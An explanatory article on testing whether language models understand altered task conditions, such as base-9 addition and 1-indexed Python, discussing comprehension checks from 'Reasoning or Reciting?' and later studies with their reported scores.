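# Checking whether a language model has understood altered task conditions

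## What does it mean to alter a task's conditions, and what does a comprehension check test?

Researchers measure a language model's skills, such as answering questions, adding numbers and writing code, with sets of questions whose answers they already know. A model that scores well may have learned a general procedure, or it may have learned the task only in the form most common in its training text. One way to tell which is to keep the task but change a condition that people normally take for granted. For example, researchers can ask for sums in base 9, or for the output of a Python program in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0.

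*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this systematically across eleven tasks, ranging from arithmetic and programming to chess openings and guitar chords. Its simplest example is the sum 27+62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9.

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and addition works the way children learn it at school, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. In the sum 27 + 62, the right-hand column holds 7 and 2, which make nine. Base 9 writes nine as 10, so the 0 stays and the 1 moves left. The next column holds 2, 6 and the carried 1, which also make nine, so the result is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because 27 in base 9 is 2×9+7, or 25, 62 is 6×9+2, or 56, and 25+56 is 81, which is 9×9, or 100 in base 9.

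### Tasks, worlds and prompts

Wu and colleagues write a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, which maps an input $x$ to an output $y$ under a "world" $w$, the set of conditions that the task relies on. For addition, $x$ is the pair of numerals and $w$ includes the number base, so the same $x$ can give 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. The default world, $w^{\text{default}}$, holds the conditions behind most examples of the task in ordinary text, such as base 10. A counterfactual world, $w^{\text{cf}}$, replaces at least one of these with a counterfactual condition, such as base 9.

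A counterfactual condition need not be strange. Base 9 is an old idea, and the programming languages MATLAB and R count list positions from 1. Wu and colleagues wanted variations on usual conditions, and they state that they did not look for conditions outside human experience or missing from the models' training data.

The word "counterfactual" is also used for questions about how past events could have gone differently, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with such questions, nobody can observe the outcome that did not occur, as *Better Think Thrice* (2026) points out. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, test language models on a problem of this sort, in which the model must infer the random noise in an observed case and apply it to a hypothetical one.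 Base-9 addition involves no such change to past events, and anyone can compute the answer by hand.

The model learns about the world from its prompt, the text it receives. This has two parts: $\text{prompt}_f$ states the task and the input, and $\text{prompt}_w$ states the world. In the arithmetic task, $\text{prompt}_w$ tells the model to assume that all numbers are in base 9 and lists the nine digits, while $\text{prompt}_f$ asks for 27+62. The model's answer is then

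$$h(f, w, x) = \arg\max_{y'} P_{\text{LM}}\big(y' \mid \text{prompt}_f(f, x),\ \text{prompt}_w(w)\big),$$

or in words, the output $y'$ that the model finds most probable given both parts. (In practice the software that generates the text only approximates this maximum.) The split will matter below, because a model can go wrong over either part.

### Why a gap suggested a narrow skill

Accuracy in a world is the share of inputs for which $h(f, w, x)$ equals the correct output $f_w(x)$. The accuracy gap is accuracy under the default condition minus accuracy under the counterfactual condition. A model that got 95 of 100 sums right in base 10 and 40 of 100 right in base 9 would have a gap of 55 percentage points.

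Researchers already worried that a model may simply recall the answers to individual test questions that leaked onto the web and into its training text. New questions of the same type address that worry, but if they are all in base 10, they can't show whether a model has learned addition in general or only in base 10. In slides on the work, Wu and colleagues contrast a procedure $\text{ADD}_{\text{base}}(a, b)$, which takes the base as a setting, with one that works only in base 10. A model with the general procedure should score about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while a model with the narrow one should do far worse in base 9. The gap between the two scores thus became a measure of how much a skill depends on familiar conditions.

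Wu and colleagues note that this inference holds only if the task is about equally hard under both sets of conditions. One pattern in their arithmetic results suggests that familiarity explains the drop in performance better than difficulty does. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. The models still did better than guessing on most altered tasks. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign of some general skill, and they placed reasoning and reciting on a continuum.

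"Better than guessing" means above the chance level, the score that random answers would earn. Chance is close to zero for two-digit sums and usually 50% for yes-or-no questions, where scores need careful interpretation. In the chess task, the model judges whether a four-move opening is legal, and in the counterfactual version the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares. Wu and colleagues chose openings that are legal under exactly one of the two setups, so a model that understood ordinary chess perfectly but overlooked the swap would get every altered item wrong. Its score of zero would be far below chance, but would not show whether the model could have played by the new setup.

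Scores also depend on whether the model writes out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before its answer. In 2023 researchers usually had to ask for one, and Wu and colleagues ran most of their tasks both with and without the request "Let's think step by step." Developers have since trained models to do this without being asked. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method as further training on problems that come with a written chain of thought and an answer, often followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Writing out the steps helps with column addition, since the model can record each carry instead of producing "100" in one go.

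The base still matters, at least for smaller models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight openly available reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem in a large set, with numbers of up to ten digits. The base-7 prompts stated the base and the rule for carrying. Every base-10 addition problem got at least one correct answer, but in base-7 multiplication, the worst of the four combinations of base and operation, an average of 40% of the problems got none. These models have 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters and are well short of the strongest systems of 2026.

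### Four explanations of a gap

A gap between a model's scores on the original and altered tasks can have at least four causes. The model may have ignored the stated condition, it may have misread the condition, its skill may not carry over to the new condition, or the altered task may be harder for any person or model. Only the third cause supports the conclusion that the model's ability is narrow.

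The sum 27+62 can illustrate all of them. A model that ignores the change of base will answer 89. This is the default answer, correct in base 10 but wrong in base 9, which has no digit 9. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests models on school arithmetic with altered rules and counts such answers separately as reversions to standard mathematics. It calls an answer that is wrong under both the old and new rules a "novel error."

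Different misreadings produce different wrong answers. If the model adds 27 and 62 as ordinary base-10 numbers and converts only their sum, 89, to base 9, it answers 108. If it reads the two numbers correctly in base 9 but reports the total in base 10, it answers 81. In both cases the model has noticed the condition but applied it to the wrong part of the problem. The question itself may also be ambiguous. One of the *MatheMagic* rules converts the result to another base, so 123+10 should give 205 in base 8. However, the standing instructions require answers in decimal numbers only, which a careful reader could take as a request for 133.

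A dispute over GSM-Symbolic shows how much this can matter. The test alters school word problems, sometimes by adding a detail meant to be irrelevant. Models did much worse on the altered problems, and many people concluded that they were matching patterns. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new run with GPT-4o and two Claude models. The large drop recurred only when the test included items in which the added detail might reasonably affect the calculation. Without those items, the drop was far smaller. On this account, much of the drop came from models interpreting the questions differently from the people who wrote them.

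A model whose addition skill does not transfer to the new base might answer 90. It carries correctly out of the right-hand column, but when the next column adds up to nine, it writes 9 as it would in base 10. The model evidently understood the condition, since the first carry is correct, but it reverts to base 10 partway through.

An altered task may also simply be harder. The example 27+62 needs no carries in base 10 but two in base 9. Wu and colleagues concede the general point. They write that one could argue base 11 is harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, and that base 9 is harder because its sums have more digits on average. An objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Their melody task has a similar problem. A musician asked for the fourth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step.

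Wu and colleagues raise the objection in their slides that people struggle with base 9 too. They reply that people may do worse under time pressure but could succeed with enough time, so poor performance doesn't mean they lack the ability. They did not test this hypothesis. Others have compared people and models directly, using analogies between strings of letters in a reordered alphabet. Human accuracy stayed comparably high while that of GPT models fell, according to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). But a task can be harder for a model for reasons that don't affect people. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the drop to difficulty with counting, a known weakness of language models that the reordered alphabet happens to expose.

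Wrong answers are harder to interpret in practice than in these illustrations. A model that writes 89 may have overlooked the base, or it may have registered the base but been unable to add in it and fallen back on base-10 addition. Only the second failure is a lack of skill, but both produce the same answer.

### The comprehension check

A comprehension check is meant to show which of these has happened. It is a simpler question, asked under the same stated condition, to test whether the model has understood that condition. Wu and colleagues call it a counterfactual comprehension check, or CCC. Formally, it is another task, $g_w$, with its own input $x'$ and output $y'$. The prompt's description of the world stays the same, word for word, and only the question changes. Wu and colleagues put the check and the main question in a single prompt for some tasks and asked them separately for the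 others.

The check has to meet two requirements. Its answer must differ between the two worlds:

$$g_{w^{\text{cf}}}(x') \neq g_{w^{\text{default}}}(x').$$

And it must be much simpler than $f_w$.

For base 9, the check is to ask the model what number comes after 78. The answer is 79 in base 10 and 80 in base 9, so the reply shows which base the model is using. Asking for the number after 75 would be useless, because the answer is 76 in both bases.

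The main task needs the same safeguard. The sum 12+13 is 25 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignored the base would get credit for it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Reasoning or Reciting?*, included only base-9 sums whose result differs from the base-10 one. O'Brien and colleagues kept items where the standard and altered answers match, so the standard answer is right on about 20% of their items. GPT-5 scored 19.8% when given neither the altered rule nor examples of it, which is the score expected from ordinary arithmetic. Given the rule but no examples, it scored 83.7%.

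The check also needs to be simple. If it were as demanding as the task, a wrong reply could again mean either that the model missed the condition or that it could not do the work. The easier the check, the more likely it is that a wrong reply means the model missed the condition. A high score would indicate that the prompt conveys the condition, which makes an ignored or misread condition a less likely cause of the gap in performance between the original and altered tasks. The remaining explanations are that the model's skill does not carry over or that the altered task is harder for anyone, and the check cannot distinguish between them.

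Wu and colleagues changed their account of what the check protects against. In 2023 they wrote that a model that ignores the instructions has still failed, though not necessarily at the altered task. Their 2024 version says more firmly that such a failure "would not reflect a lack of generalizable task abilities." This later claim relies more on the check to identify the models that never took in the condition.

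Wu and colleagues had no measure of whether a comprehension check was simple enough. They call their designs heuristic and say that they relied on intuition to find a $g_w$ "simpler" than $f_w$ (the quotation marks are theirs). For base 9 the intuition seems sound, since most people would rather count one step past 78 than add 27 and 62, although that one step already requires a carry.

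## How were the first comprehension checks designed, and what did models score?

Wu and colleagues wrote a check for each kind of task and gave both the tasks and the checks to four closed models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four are long out of date, but later arguments about comprehension checks start from their scores. The scores are hard to compare across checks because a model that missed the new condition entirely would still get 50% on one check but 0% on another. A score of 26% on the second check is therefore a sign that the model applied the condition at least some of the time.

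### The successor question

For the main arithmetic task, the researchers drew 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases: 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. To check comprehension, they asked the model for the number that comes after a given one. Their published example is in base 11, which needs an eleventh digit, A. They told the model to assume base 11, listed the digits and asked, "what is the next number after 11A?" They then added the hint "Do this by counting the few preceding numbers and completing the sequence." The answer is 120, because A is the highest digit and adding one carries into the next column. For 78 in base 9, a model that followed the hint would write something like 76, 77, 78 and then 80.

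The prompt for the sums has no such hint. At most, it includes an instruction to think step by step. The hint makes a model that understands the base less likely to fail the check for lack of a method, but it also gives the model more help with the check than with the task. In slides on the work, Wu and colleagues show the successor question without the hint, though the published scores come from the version that includes it.

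Each base has 200 check items. Half are the 100 smallest numbers that end in the base's highest digit. In base 9 these are 8, 18, 28 and so on, and adding 1 to each requires a carry, giving 10, 20, 30 and so on. The other half end in 0 and need no carry. Wu and colleagues wanted to test whether a model carries when needed and only then. A model that had merely learned to always carry would do well on the first half and badly on the second.

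The items that end in 0 have the same answer in base 9 and base 10. The number after 10, for example, is 11 in both bases. Half of the check therefore doesn't show which base a model is using, and these items break the researchers' own requirement that a check's answer differ between the two worlds. A model that overlooked the base and counted in base 10 would get these 100 items right and the 100 carry items wrong, for a score of 50%.

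Two of the four models scored close to that. In base 9, Claude got 47.5% and PaLM-2 got 53.5%. PaLM-2 also got 51.5% in base 8. All four models had perfect scores on the base-10 version, so they had no trouble with counting itself. The table gives each model's check score, followed by its accuracy on the sums with chain of thought (both in %).

| Model | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
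|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.0 / 60.2 | 90.0 / 38.6 | 100 / 98.2 | 91.0 / 56.5 | 100 / 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.5 / 12.6 | 77.0 / 9.8 | 100 / 99.0 | 56.0 / 2.7 | 95.5 / 17.7 |
| Claude 1.3 | 64.5 / 1.4 | 47.5 / 0.9 | 100 / 98.7 | 41.0 / 4.0 | 77.5 / 6.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 51.5 / 1.1 | 53.5 / 0.6 | 100 / 82.2 | 72.0 / 0.5 | 93.5 / 1.2 |

The published tables combine the two halves of the check into one score, but a little algebra shows how much of it must come from the carry items. Let $c$ be the percentage of carry items that a model gets right, and $z$ the percentage of items ending in 0. The combined score is

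$$s = \frac{c + z}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad c = 2s - z \geq 2s - 100,$$

since $z$ cannot exceed 100. GPT-4's 90% in base 9 thus guarantees only 80% on the items that distinguish the bases. GPT-3.5's 77% guarantees 54%, and its 56% in base 11 guarantees a mere 12%. For PaLM-2 in base 9 the figure is 7%. The real values are higher if a model also missed some of the numbers ending in 0. Claude must have missed a few, because 47.5% is 95 right answers out of 200, which leaves at least five of the easy items wrong.

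A score near 50% is consistent with a model ignoring the base, but the model could also have got about half of each kind of question right. In base 11, a model can't ignore the base by treating every number as base 10, since 11A is not a base-10 number. It might instead continue through the alphabet and answer 11B, which would be correct in base 16, and still get the numbers ending in 0 right.

GPT-4's accuracy gap in base 9 is almost 60 percentage points, even though it scored 90% on the comprehension check. In base 8, GPT-3.5 scored 96.5% on the check but got only 12.6% of the sums right. In both cases, the model is unlikely to have simply overlooked the base. Claude and PaLM-2, however, got fewer than 1% of the base-9 sums right, and it is unclear from their check scores whether they recognized that the numbers were in base 9.

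The size of the gap also depends on whether the model writes out its steps. With chain of thought, GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 sums rose from 23.4% to 38.6%, but its accuracy in base 8 fell from 82.3% to 60.2%. PaLM-2's accuracy in base 16 fell from 23.4% to 1.2%. The successor question has only one version, which includes the hint, so the same check score has to be used for both ways of asking the main question.

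The comprehension check also has to cover longer sums. GPT-4's base-9 accuracy fell to 32.2% on three-digit sums and 14.6% on four-digit ones, compared with 87.1% and 83.4% in base 10. The model presumably understood "base-9" equally well regardless of the length of the sum.

### Indexing from 1

For programming, Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that positions in lists, strings and tuples (a kind of fixed list) count from 1. The programs come from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems. In the main version of the task, the model is given a correct program and some test inputs and must work out what the program prints.

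A program written for Python can behave differently under the new rule, so the researchers deleted each program's description of its purpose and renamed its function to "function". They also dropped every test case that uses position 0, which no longer exists. That left 150 programs with 969 test cases. The main score counts only the 113 test cases whose output differs between ThonPy and Python.

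The check sits in the same prompt as the program. Five one-line expressions follow each program, which makes 750 check items in all. The published example contains these five:

| Check item | Answer in Python | Answer in ThonPy |
|---|---|---|
| `"qrstu"[4]` | u | t |
| `"qrs"[:2]` | qr | q |
| `[4, 5, 6].pop(2)` | 6 | 5 |
| `list(range(3))` | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| `list(enumerate("qrstuv"))` | letters numbered from 0 | letters numbered from 1 |

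The first line selects the character at position 4. In Python, the letter q is at position 0, so position 4 holds u. In ThonPy, q is at position 1, so position 4 holds t. The second line selects everything before position 2, which is two letters in Python and one in ThonPy.

All five answers on the ThonPy check differ between Python and ThonPy, so a model that ignored the new indexing would get none of them right. Claude's score of 37.3% therefore means it applied the new indexing in a fair number of cases. Its higher score of 47.5% in base 9 is less informative, because Claude could have got it without ever applying base 9.

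The ThonPy prompt also includes a long explanation of the rule, followed by worked examples, one of which is that `"abcde"[4]` equals "d". The check item `"qrstu"[4]` is nearly the same example with different letters, so a model could answer it by matching the pattern, without understanding more broadly how counting from 1 affects a program.

With chain of thought, the models scored as follows (in %). PaLM-2 is missing because it could not produce long enough answers.

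| Model | Programs, Python | Programs, ThonPy | Check, Python | Check, ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 10.6 | 94.1 | 25.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 36.3 | 6.2 | 85.1 | 37.3 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have similar accuracy gaps, of about 49 and 43 points, which one would probably explain the same way without the check. On the check, GPT-4 got nine in ten of the one-liners right, but GPT-3.5 got only about one in four, despite the worked examples. GPT-3.5 could evaluate such expressions, since it scored 94.1% on them in ordinary Python. Failing to take in the indexing rule can therefore explain only a small part of GPT-4's gap, but it could explain most of GPT-3.5's.

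Wu and colleagues also had the models write programs in ThonPy. On the 53 problems whose standard solution breaks under the new indexing, GPT-4 solved 82.5% in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy at the first attempt, without chain of thought. This task has no separate check, but it describes ThonPy in the same words as the one-liner task, so the researchers assumed that the one-liners show how well a model understands the rule here too. The relevant check score would then be GPT-4's lower one, 78.1% without chain of thought.

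### From word order to card games

The remaining tasks range from grammar to games. In one of them, the card game SET, players look for a set of three cards in which each attribute (color, shape, shading and number) is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. Under the altered rule, exactly two of the cards must share a number. The model receives two cards of a set and has to find the third.

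The table gives GPT-4's scores with chain of thought, as percentages. A range means there were several altered conditions. The logic check had no separate version with chain of thought.

| Task under the altered condition | Comprehension check | Default accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Check score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order: find the main verb and its subject in English with another word order | Put a three-word sentence such as "anna john saw" back into English order | 76 | 66–70 | 95–100 |
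| Logic: judge a conclusion from premises that defy common sense | Choose the true sentence from the altered premise and the original one | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Spatial: give the coordinates of objects in a room with swapped, rotated or shuffled compass directions | State the coordinates of the four directions | 98 | 9–71 | 100 |
| Drawing: write code that draws an object upside down or rotated | Draw a line at the top of the picture and turn it the same way | 86 | 47–52 | 87–99 |
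| Guitar chords: find the finger positions with one or two strings retuned | Name the first three notes on each string | 42.5 | 10–25.8 | 100 |
| Ukulele chords: the same on a retuned ukulele | Name the first three notes on each string | 20.4 | 2.8–16.7 | 100 |
| Melodies: name a given note of a famous tune in an unusual key | Name a given note of that key's scale | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Chess: judge whether an opening is legal after knights and bishops swap places | Say where the knights and bishops start | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
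| SET: find the missing card under the altered number rule | Say whether three cards form a valid set | 100 | 61 | 96 |

GPT-4 did well on every check, but the checks differ greatly in how much work they require. In the spatial task, the prompt lists the coordinates of north, south, east and west, and the model can pass the check by copying them into a form. GPT-4 did this perfectly in every version, yet when the directions were rotated by 180 degrees, it placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms, compared with about 16.7% expected from random placement. The logic check also requires little work, because one of its two options repeats a premise just stated in the prompt.

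The SET check takes much more work, because a model must apply the entire rule, attribute by attribute, to say whether three cards form a valid set. The weaker models struggled to do this even for the ordinary game. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 got 77% of these yes-or-no questions right, Claude 59% and PaLM-2 47%. Under the altered rule, they got 78%, 65% and 46%. Since their scores were about as low under the ordinary rule, the low scores under the altered rule are little evidence that the models misunderstood the change. This comparison is possible only because Wu and colleagues also ran the check under the default condition, as they did for most of their tasks.

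Some of the checks are also very small. The guitar check has 18 answers per tuning and the ukulele check 12, so one mistake lowers GPT-4's score by between five and nine points. The chess check covers only eight pieces. The researchers worried that this was too few, so they collected 15 answers for each piece, 120 in total. But they used a setting with little randomness, where a model tends to repeat itself, so the extra answers add less evidence than independent ones would. GPT-4 correctly identified where the pieces stood, but it scored 53.6% on the openings, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

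In the word-order check, Claude and GPT-3.5 did far worse with chain of thought than without it. When the object comes first and the subject last, "anna saw john" means that John saw Anna. Claude converted 99% of such sentences correctly without chain of thought but only 8% with it, and GPT-3.5 fell from 61% to 5%. Wu and colleagues found that both models often copied the sentence unchanged, presumably because it already reads as good English. They had chosen names and verbs that make sense with either person as the subject, so a model couldn't pass by picking the more sensible sentence.

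Claude's result is hard to treat as a plain fact about what Claude understood, because a check score depends on the prompt as well as the model. The description of the imaginary language was the same both times, and only the request to think step by step differed.

### Choosing a prompt by its check score

The drawing task shows how much the wording can matter. The models could not produce images directly, so they wrote code in Processing, a graphics programming language, and human judges looked at the result. Wu and colleagues worded the request in two ways. In one, they asked the model to rotate an imagined image, with a line at the top and an object such as a house in the middle, and then draw it. In the other, they explicitly told the model to draw the rotated line and the rotated house.

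Each model received the wording on which it scored best in the comprehension check. GPT-4 got the shorter request, and GPT-3.5 and Claude got the more explicit one. In preliminary experiments, the other wording lowered the check scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by more than 20 points. Claude's score dropped to almost zero with the shorter request because it did not follow the instructions.

This is a reasonable way to use a check. To measure how well a model draws rotated objects, researchers should give it the description it understands best, and the check lets them choose one without looking at the main score. But the published check scores for drawing are then the better of two, so they probably slightly overstate how well the models understand such requests in general. The finding also casts some doubt on the other tasks, because if a change of wording makes a 20-point difference in drawing,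 it might make as large a difference in base 9 or ThonPy, where the researchers report results for only one wording.

### High and low scores

When a model does well on the check, as GPT-4 usually does, Wu and colleagues take the accuracy gap as evidence that its abstract ability to do the task is limited. When a model does badly, they grant that misunderstanding could also cause the gap. They still think many of these gaps are too large to dismiss. Some run from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy, which they regard as a strong sign that the models use procedures that work only under the default condition.

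They also take some failed checks as signs of overfitting, meaning that a skill is too closely fitted to the usual form of the task. For example, GPT-3.5 could evaluate one-liners in Python but not in ThonPy.

The argument from the size of the gap is the weakest part of this. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.7% in base 10 to 0.9% in base 9, but the test leaves out sums with the same answer in both bases, so a model that never noticed the base would show the same drop. Wu and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section, where they write that an imperfect check score does not let them fully separate poor performance from poor comprehension. They add that the check is itself a nontrivial task, so its score may understate what a model has understood.

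### The gap in later models

In studies from 2025 and 2026, the accuracy gap ranges from zero to about 34 points, depending on the model and on how much work remains once it has understood the new rule. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how large the gap is for those models.

The smallest gaps come from a very simple task. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a written commentary on a soccer shootout with five shots per team and asked who had won. In the altered versions, a team might score by missing the net or win by having the fewest points. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, answered every question correctly under all seven sets of rules, so their gap was zero.

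Models without special training in reasoning did worse, though often only slightly. When missing the net earned the points, the average score fell from 98.8% to 95.6% for the five cheaper models and from 93.7% to 84.6% for the seven more expensive ones. Google's Gemma 2, an older open model with 27 billion parameters, fell from 81% to 48%.

Albright and colleagues did not add a comprehension check, but their task comes close to being one. Counting to five is no harder than many of the checks from 2023, and most of the difficulty is in continuing to apply the changed rule. A model that credited hits instead of misses would name the wrong winner in every match except a draw. Each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, so about 25% of matches end in a draw, and such a model would score about 25%. The two reasoning models scored 100%, so they clearly applied the rule.

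Even so, a gap reappeared when the prompt included three solved examples. DeepSeek-R1 got 98% under the ordinary rules and 88% when misses counted. The Nvidia model got 100% and 94%. Albright and colleagues suspect that the models were not used to this style of prompt. The comparison with the earlier perfect scores isn't quite fair, because this round's questions came from the half that models had found harder. But the same questions were used under the ordinary rules, so their difficulty does not obviously explain why scores fell more under the altered rule.

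The gap is far larger in a study of small models on harder problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which they had trained further on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They altered competition-style problems by replacing a real mathematical rule with a false one stated in the problem. One rule puts addition and subtraction before multiplication, so 2+3×4 would be 20 instead of 14. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The researchers altered only some of the ordinary problems, so part of the drop may come from which ones they chose.

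Chen and colleagues had three doctoral students review 50 of the altered problems, and the students judged about 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable. This review helps guard against badly written questions, but it can't show whether the models understood the new rules. The researchers conclude that the models recite what they have memorized, and they describe a case in which the model used the standard order of operations instead of the new one. Without a comprehension check on the models, it is unclear how many of the failures were like this and how many came from models that tried to follow the new rule but made mistakes.

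Small reasoning models still struggle with number bases, but their scores depend heavily on how many attempts they get. In the base-7 experiments by Liu and colleagues, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 8% of three-digit additions at the first attempt, close to GPT-3.5's 9.8% in base 9. With 32 attempts, it solved 98% of the same problems at least once. Guessing could not produce that many correct three-digit sums, so the model must have been able to work in base 7, though unreliably. On multiplication with numbers of seven or more digits, it never produced a right answer in 32 attempts.

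A larger model with 14 billion parameters solved 14% of six-digit multiplications in base 7 on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. The study has no comprehension check, but the repeated attempts are useful for designing one. A model may follow the stated base in one answer but not in the next, and a check that takes a single answer per item would not detect this inconsistency.

Larger and newer models make mistakes too, as GPT-5 did in *MatheMagic*. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, got the base-5 sum 411+421200 wrong, answering 422211 instead of 422111. The prompt gave examples and a reminder of the base, and the model wrote out its reasoning.

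This example has no comprehension check, but the wrong answer shows that the model evidently understood the base and slipped in a single column. The model did not use ordinary base-10 addition, which would have given 421611. Every digit in its answer is a legal base-5 digit, and it carried correctly into the thousands column. Only the hundreds digit is wrong, where 2 and 4 make 11 in base 5 and the model should have written 1.

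## Why does answering the check take the same computation as the task?

Despite DeepSeek-V3's slip in base 5, a reader can tell that the model understood the base, but only because it did nearly all of the addition correctly. A comprehension check should show the same understanding without requiring the addition. This is difficult because a model can show that it understands base 9 only by doing something in base 9, and the simplest things to do in base 9 are steps of addition.

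### Counting is a special case of adding

In base 9, the right-hand column of 47+35 adds up to twelve. The model has to determine that this is more than 8, subtract nine, write the remaining 3, and carry 1. The next column then adds up to eight, so the answer is 83.

A model can find the digit sums in more than one way. The worked examples for base 16 in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023) give each sum directly in that base, such as C+D=19. The worked examples in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) first add the two digits in base 10, compare the total with the highest digit allowed, and then work out what to write and carry.

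The successor question goes through the same steps. The number after 78 is 78+1, so in the notation of Wu and colleagues' slides

$$\text{next}_9(n) = \text{ADD}_9(n, 1).$$

The check is the same addition task with the second number fixed at 1. To add 1 to 78 in base 9, the model first adds 8 and 1. The sum is nine, which is more than the largest digit, 8, so the model writes 0 and carries 1 to get 80.

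Addition uses many more digit sums than the successor question does. Base 9 has 81 ordered pairs of digits, and 36 of them add up to nine or more. The successor question uses only one of these 36, 8+1, which always leaves 0 after the carry. A model could answer every item by changing 8 to 0 and raising the next digit by one, without being able to compute that 7+5 leaves 3. GPT-4's scores of 90% on the base-9 check and 38.6% on the sums would fit this explanation.

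In principle, a model could do the whole task by counting. Since 27 in base 9 is twenty-five, it could start at 62 and count up twenty-five steps to reach 100. But if each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole count would be right only 78% of the time.

An easier successor question would not help in base 9. The next number differs between base 9 and base 10 only when the starting number ends in 8, and every such number requires a carry in base 9. Because the check needs the two answers to differ, it must include carrying, the hardest step of the task. A wrong answer may then mean that the model missed the base, or that it knew the base but failed to carry.

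In bases above 10, a check can test knowledge of the base with hardly any arithmetic. For example, the number after 19 is 1A in base 11 but 20 in base 10, so the model must leave out a carry that it would normally make. Wu and colleagues did not use such items. All of their check numbers end in 0 or in the highest digit.

### Conversion can be harder than the task

Another way to test whether a model understands base 9 is to ask it to convert 27 from base 9 to base 10. The answer is 2×9+7, or 25. This test works for more numbers than counting does, because the answer differs from the base-10 default for every number of two or more digits, not only for those ending in 8.

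However, to convert a number, the model has to know that the second digit counts nines and the third counts eighty-ones, and it has to multiply each digit by its place value. Column addition requires neither, and people routinely add in base 10 without doing that multiplication. The table compares the three kinds of question.

| Step | Adding 47+35 in base 9 | Finding the number after 78 in base 9 | Converting 27 from base 9 to base 10 |
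|---|---|---|---|
| Add digits | Any pair, such as 7+5 | Only a digit and 1 | Ordinary base-10 addition |
| Notice a total above 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Write what remains after taking away nine | Yes, here 3 | Yes, but always 0 | No |
| Carry 1 to the next base-9 column | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiply by place values | No | No | Yes, 2×9 |

A model may therefore fail to convert numbers that it could add. *KhatianDoc* (2026), a test built on Bengali land records, gave models strings of symbols as text, along with the rule for converting them from base 16, and asked for a decimal. Always answering with the average value, 0.3935, would have given a mean error of 0.237. Every model that returned usable numbers did worse, with errors between 0.40 and 0.42. Having the rule in the prompt was not enough, though the unfamiliar symbols may have added to the difficulty.

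The opposite problem arises when a model converts well. Let $C$ stand for conversion from base 9 to base 10, and $C^{-1}$ for conversion back. Then

$$\text{ADD}_9(a, b) = C^{-1}\big(C(a) + C(b)\big).$$

To add 27 and 62 in base 9 this way, a model has to convert them to 25 and 56, add those, and convert 81 back to 100, which takes repeated division by nine. The models of 2023 already added two-digit numbers in base 10 almost perfectly, so a model that passed the check by converting in both directions would have everything it needed to do the sums.

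Models sometimes convert to base 10 to add in another base. In one of the reasoning traces that Nguyen and colleagues collected, a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7 by converting them to 48 and 35, adding those to get 83, and converting back to 146. It also adds the two numbers directly. Another trace ends in 116, the default base-10 answer. Prompts written by language models also differ on the method. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) includes one for base 16 with advice to convert B7 and 5B to 183 and 91 first, and one for base 9 with advice to carry.

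Base conversion complicates a distinction between altered tasks that require real understanding of the new condition and those that allow a shortcut. Wu and colleagues worry about the shortcut, in which the model maps the input back to the usual conditions and solves it there. They put number bases in the first group, but converting to base 10 is also a mapping back to the usual conditions, though a laborious one. A model that relies on conversion understands base 9 and gets the right answers, yet does all its adding in base 10.

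No published study appears to have used conversion as a comprehension check. Asking for conversion in only one direction would be more cautious, because the model would still lack a way to write its result in base 9.

### Indexing a string is already running a program

The programming task has the same overlap. One program in the ThonPy prompt adds up the even numbers at every second position of a list, starting at position 1. For the list `[4, 88]`, it visits only position 1. That position holds 88 in Python and 4 in ThonPy, so these are the two sums.

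To answer the task, a model has to pass the list to the function, find its length, work out which positions to visit, look up the number at each, test whether it is even and add up the results. The check item `"qrstu"[4]` requires only the lookup, but that is still a small piece of program execution. The model must recognize the brackets as indexing, count to the right letter and return it.

Wu and colleagues say they "do not see an easy way" to build a ThonPy check that is fully separate from program evaluation, so they expect its scores to underestimate the models' understanding.

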